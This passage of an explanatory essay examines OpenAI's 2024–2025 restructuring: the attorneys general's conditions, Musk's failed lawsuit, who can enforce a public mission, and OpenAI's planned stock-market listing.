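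OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The signers argued that a fair price was irrelevant because no sum could buy the nonprofit as much influence over AGI as it already had by controlling a leading developer. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

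OpenAI's main defence was that its competitors could all offer investors and staff ordinary shares. The signers replied that a charity's purpose is not to gain market share, and that competitive strength helps the mission only if the world is better off if OpenAI builds AGI first rather than another company. They thought the best reason to believe this was the nonprofit's duty to the public, which the plan would remove.

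This argument is strong legally but weaker in practice. If OpenAI had been unable to raise money and had fallen far behind, the nonprofit would have had full control of a laboratory that no longer mattered much. The signers answered that OpenAI could help someone else. In the OpenAI Charter (a 2018 statement of principles, not a legal charter), OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to assist it. But few people would expect a company with thousands of employees to do that willingly.

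The signers had a stronger argument when they asked why nonprofit control had to end. Investors had complained mostly about the unfamiliar profit caps, and OpenAI had not explained why it couldn't simplify those and leave the nonprofit in charge, as it did six months later.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Fortune reported that Altman said it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", but that the mission ruled this out. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The department has reason to claim credit, but the timing and the two open investigations make its claim believable.

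Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions". Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* found that the letter read more like an answer to Musk, whose name appeared in it nearly twenty times.

Obsolete also noted that, under the new plan, the nonprofit would no longer manage the business directly. It would instead be a shareholder with the power to hire and fire directors, an arrangement investors know well. The Not For Private Gain group wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May, and negotiations continued for another five months.

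### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general let the final plan proceed without approving it. Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" on 28 October 2025, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. In return, OpenAI accepted twenty conditions, by Not For Private Gain's count, including the powers over directors and safety that the Foundation now holds.

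| | Before the change | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the directors and can halt a release |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | Not mentioned | Restored, but not in the legal charter |
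| Who could object if the company neglected its mission | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit | Shareholders only | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit and the conditions |

The rise from $30 billion to $130 billion exaggerates what the bargaining achieved, because OpenAI's value rose too. The reported $30 billion was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. At October's valuation of $500 billion, the same percentages would have been worth about $45 billion to $95 billion. The nonprofit therefore got at least $35 billion more than the share first reported would have given it, and it gave up less control. However, the $30 billion figure was only a press report, and Musk's bid probably helped to raise the final amount.

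Some conditions are less binding than they appear. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the OpenAI Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Delaware's terms have the company use the Charter's principles, and California's memorandum requires OpenAI to publish them. But Not For Private Gain points out that the Charter's promise to stop competing would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

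Bonta also bargained for things that had little to do with AGI. Six of the memorandum's nine opening recitals concern OpenAI's jobs, growth and commitment to California, and the first condition is that both headquarters stay in the state. Employment is a fair concern for a state official, but most of the public that OpenAI's mission is meant to serve lives outside California and Delaware, and no one else was negotiating on their behalf.

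### If OpenAI tried again

Suppose an investor offers OpenAI $200 billion in 2028 if the Foundation surrenders its special shares. The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, which could vote to accept.

Before consenting, they would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice, since surrendering the shares would presumably count as a change of control. The 21 days do not begin until the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general could hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade a court.

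Three weeks is very little time to prepare such a case, given that Jennings's review of the 2025 reorganisation took more than a year. California would at least have some knowledge of the company already. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least annually. OpenAI can't withdraw from the memorandum without the state's written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it.

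The conditions therefore make a second restructuring visible and slow it down, but they don't prevent it. Their effect also depends on how willing the attorney general in office is to act. A successor who had campaigned on attracting technology companies might not act on the notice.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, instead brought a private lawsuit in federal court in August 2024. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, that Altman and Brockman had breached it by turning OpenAI into a business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

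Musk sought remedies that went far beyond anything the attorneys general obtained. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion into the nonprofit. He also wanted the court to dismiss Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. California's memorandum would not have blocked these remedies, because it expressly does not affect other litigation.

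After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reach a unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. According to Michigan Public, they believed he had known of the conduct he complained about more than three years before he filed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was already holding a hearing on possible remedies when the jurors' note arrived. The jury's role was advisory, but she accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

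Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so nobody has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors. The jury also did not rule on the argument of OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy that Musk gave his money without conditions and therefore had no charitable trust to enforce. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jury never considered OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival. Fortune (2026) reported that the court dismissed the claim against Microsoft as well.

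A time limit like this one makes it hard to enforce a mission that erodes slowly. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sued in 2020 would have been told that the nonprofit still controlled everything, while one who waited until the change was unmistakable might be told, as Musk was, that the suit came too late. There are good reasons for time limits, since memories fade and investors need certainty, but they favour companies that change in small steps.

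The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, because they were not parties to the case. California also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, much longer than Musk had.

Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. The Decoder (2026) reported that the appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No appeal ruling was publicly known by early December 2026. Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing, which Gonzalez Rogers said was supported by substantial evidence, before a court could consider the alleged breach.

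### Who can enforce a mission

Most of the people whom a public mission is supposed to protect cannot enforce it.

| Who objects | Against a PBC that neglects its mission | Against a charity that neglects its mission |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Generally no power over the mission itself | Can investigate and sue |
| Donor | No special right | Usually only if the gift carried enforceable conditions |
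| Shareholder | Can sue with 2% of the shares, or $2 million of them if the company is listed and that is less | A charity has no shareholders |
| Director | Can object and vote | Can object, vote and usually sue |
| Member of the public | Cannot sue over the mission | Normally cannot sue |

Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and Jennings's office described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Members of the public can write to that office but cannot make it act.

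An attorney general can use this power over OpenAI's business only through the Foundation. If the Foundation's safety committee let the company release a dangerous model, an attorney general could claim that the committee had put commercial interests ahead of the mission, but would need evidence of how its members had reasoned. Not For Private Gain therefore proposes that the states require the committee to keep written records of its decisions as it makes them. Without such records, the committee could say afterwards that it had thought the model was safe.

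Donors are in a weak position to object, and Musk's case has barely clarified their standing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let a large donor's claim reach a jury, which may encourage other donors to sue. Future donors could protect themselves better by writing conditions into the gift and naming someone who may enforce them.

In September 2026, every director of OpenAI's Foundation except Kolter and Christiano also sat on the company's board, so those directors would have been partly suing themselves if they had sued over the company's conduct. Directors otherwise seem well placed to object, because they see the documents.

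Shareholders are the remaining group that could object. In their April letter, the Not For Private Gain signers argued that a PBC's shareholders are the wrong people to guard its mission, since those with the most shares gain the most from neglecting it. No known case has enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit, so the case record gives no reason to disagree.

A stock-market listing would make it easier for OpenAI's shareholders to sue, as it did for Anthropic's. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in June 2026. At that value, a listing would lower the minimum stake a shareholder needs to sue from about $17 billion to $2 million.

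### Did OpenAI's structure bend or hold?

Sceptics can read this history as proof that companies change or abandon novel structures when they need capital. OpenAI changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025 to raise money, and Anthropic rewrote its share classes just before its flotation. The pattern is unlikely to be chance, and founders who design a structure can expect to be asked to change it the next time they need a very large sum.

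xAI fits the pattern less well. It gave up its status while raising billions, but nobody has shown that an investor asked for this. A founder may simply have found the form inconvenient.

Defenders can point out that if OpenAI had started in 2015 as an ordinary company or a PBC, its board and shareholders could have carried out the December 2024 plan with two votes. The investors wanted the plan, and Jennings and Bonta would have had no say in it. The nonprofit's right to appoint directors, the safety committee's power to halt a release and the public reports all survived or were created because a charity owned something the investors needed.

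Both readings are partly right, since the need for capital explains why the structure changed and the charitable form explains why so much of it was left. But the attorneys general also conceded a good deal, including the nonprofit's right to govern AGI and the mission's priority in decisions unrelated to safety. They might have lost a lawsuit against the company, which both states wanted to keep. Even the Not For Private Gain group, which much preferred the final terms to the first plan, wrote that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" the charitable mission.

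This protection also makes good changes harder. OpenAI spent ten months negotiating in public while $6.6 billion of investment depended on the outcome, and the directors of a struggling laboratory might wish they had xAI's freedom to change its structure. Anthropic chose a middle course, with a Trust that is hard for stockholders to remove. But no charity controls the company, so no attorney general has a comparable right to step in if the trustees and founders agree to weaken the Trust.

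### OpenAI's own listing

On 8 June 2026, three weeks after the verdict in Musk's case, OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a stock-market listing. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had made no final decision on timing. Altman later tied the timing to safety, and the company had not set a date by early December.

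Companies often rewrite their charters when they list, as Anthropic did, so the attorneys general's conditions may soon be tested. California's 21-day notice requirement covers changes of control, changes to the mission, moves out of the state and material cuts to the Foundation's special rights. An ordinary sale of shares would not by itself trigger it. Delaware asked for advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", a broader phrase that could well cover a new charter for a listed company.

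A confidential filing lets the US securities regulator comment on a draft before the public sees it. The company must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. OpenAI's filing would have to describe the rights attached to each class of shares, and probably the undisclosed terms of the Foundation's warrant. Outsiders could then estimate for the first time what the nonprofit received in exchange for the profits above the caps.
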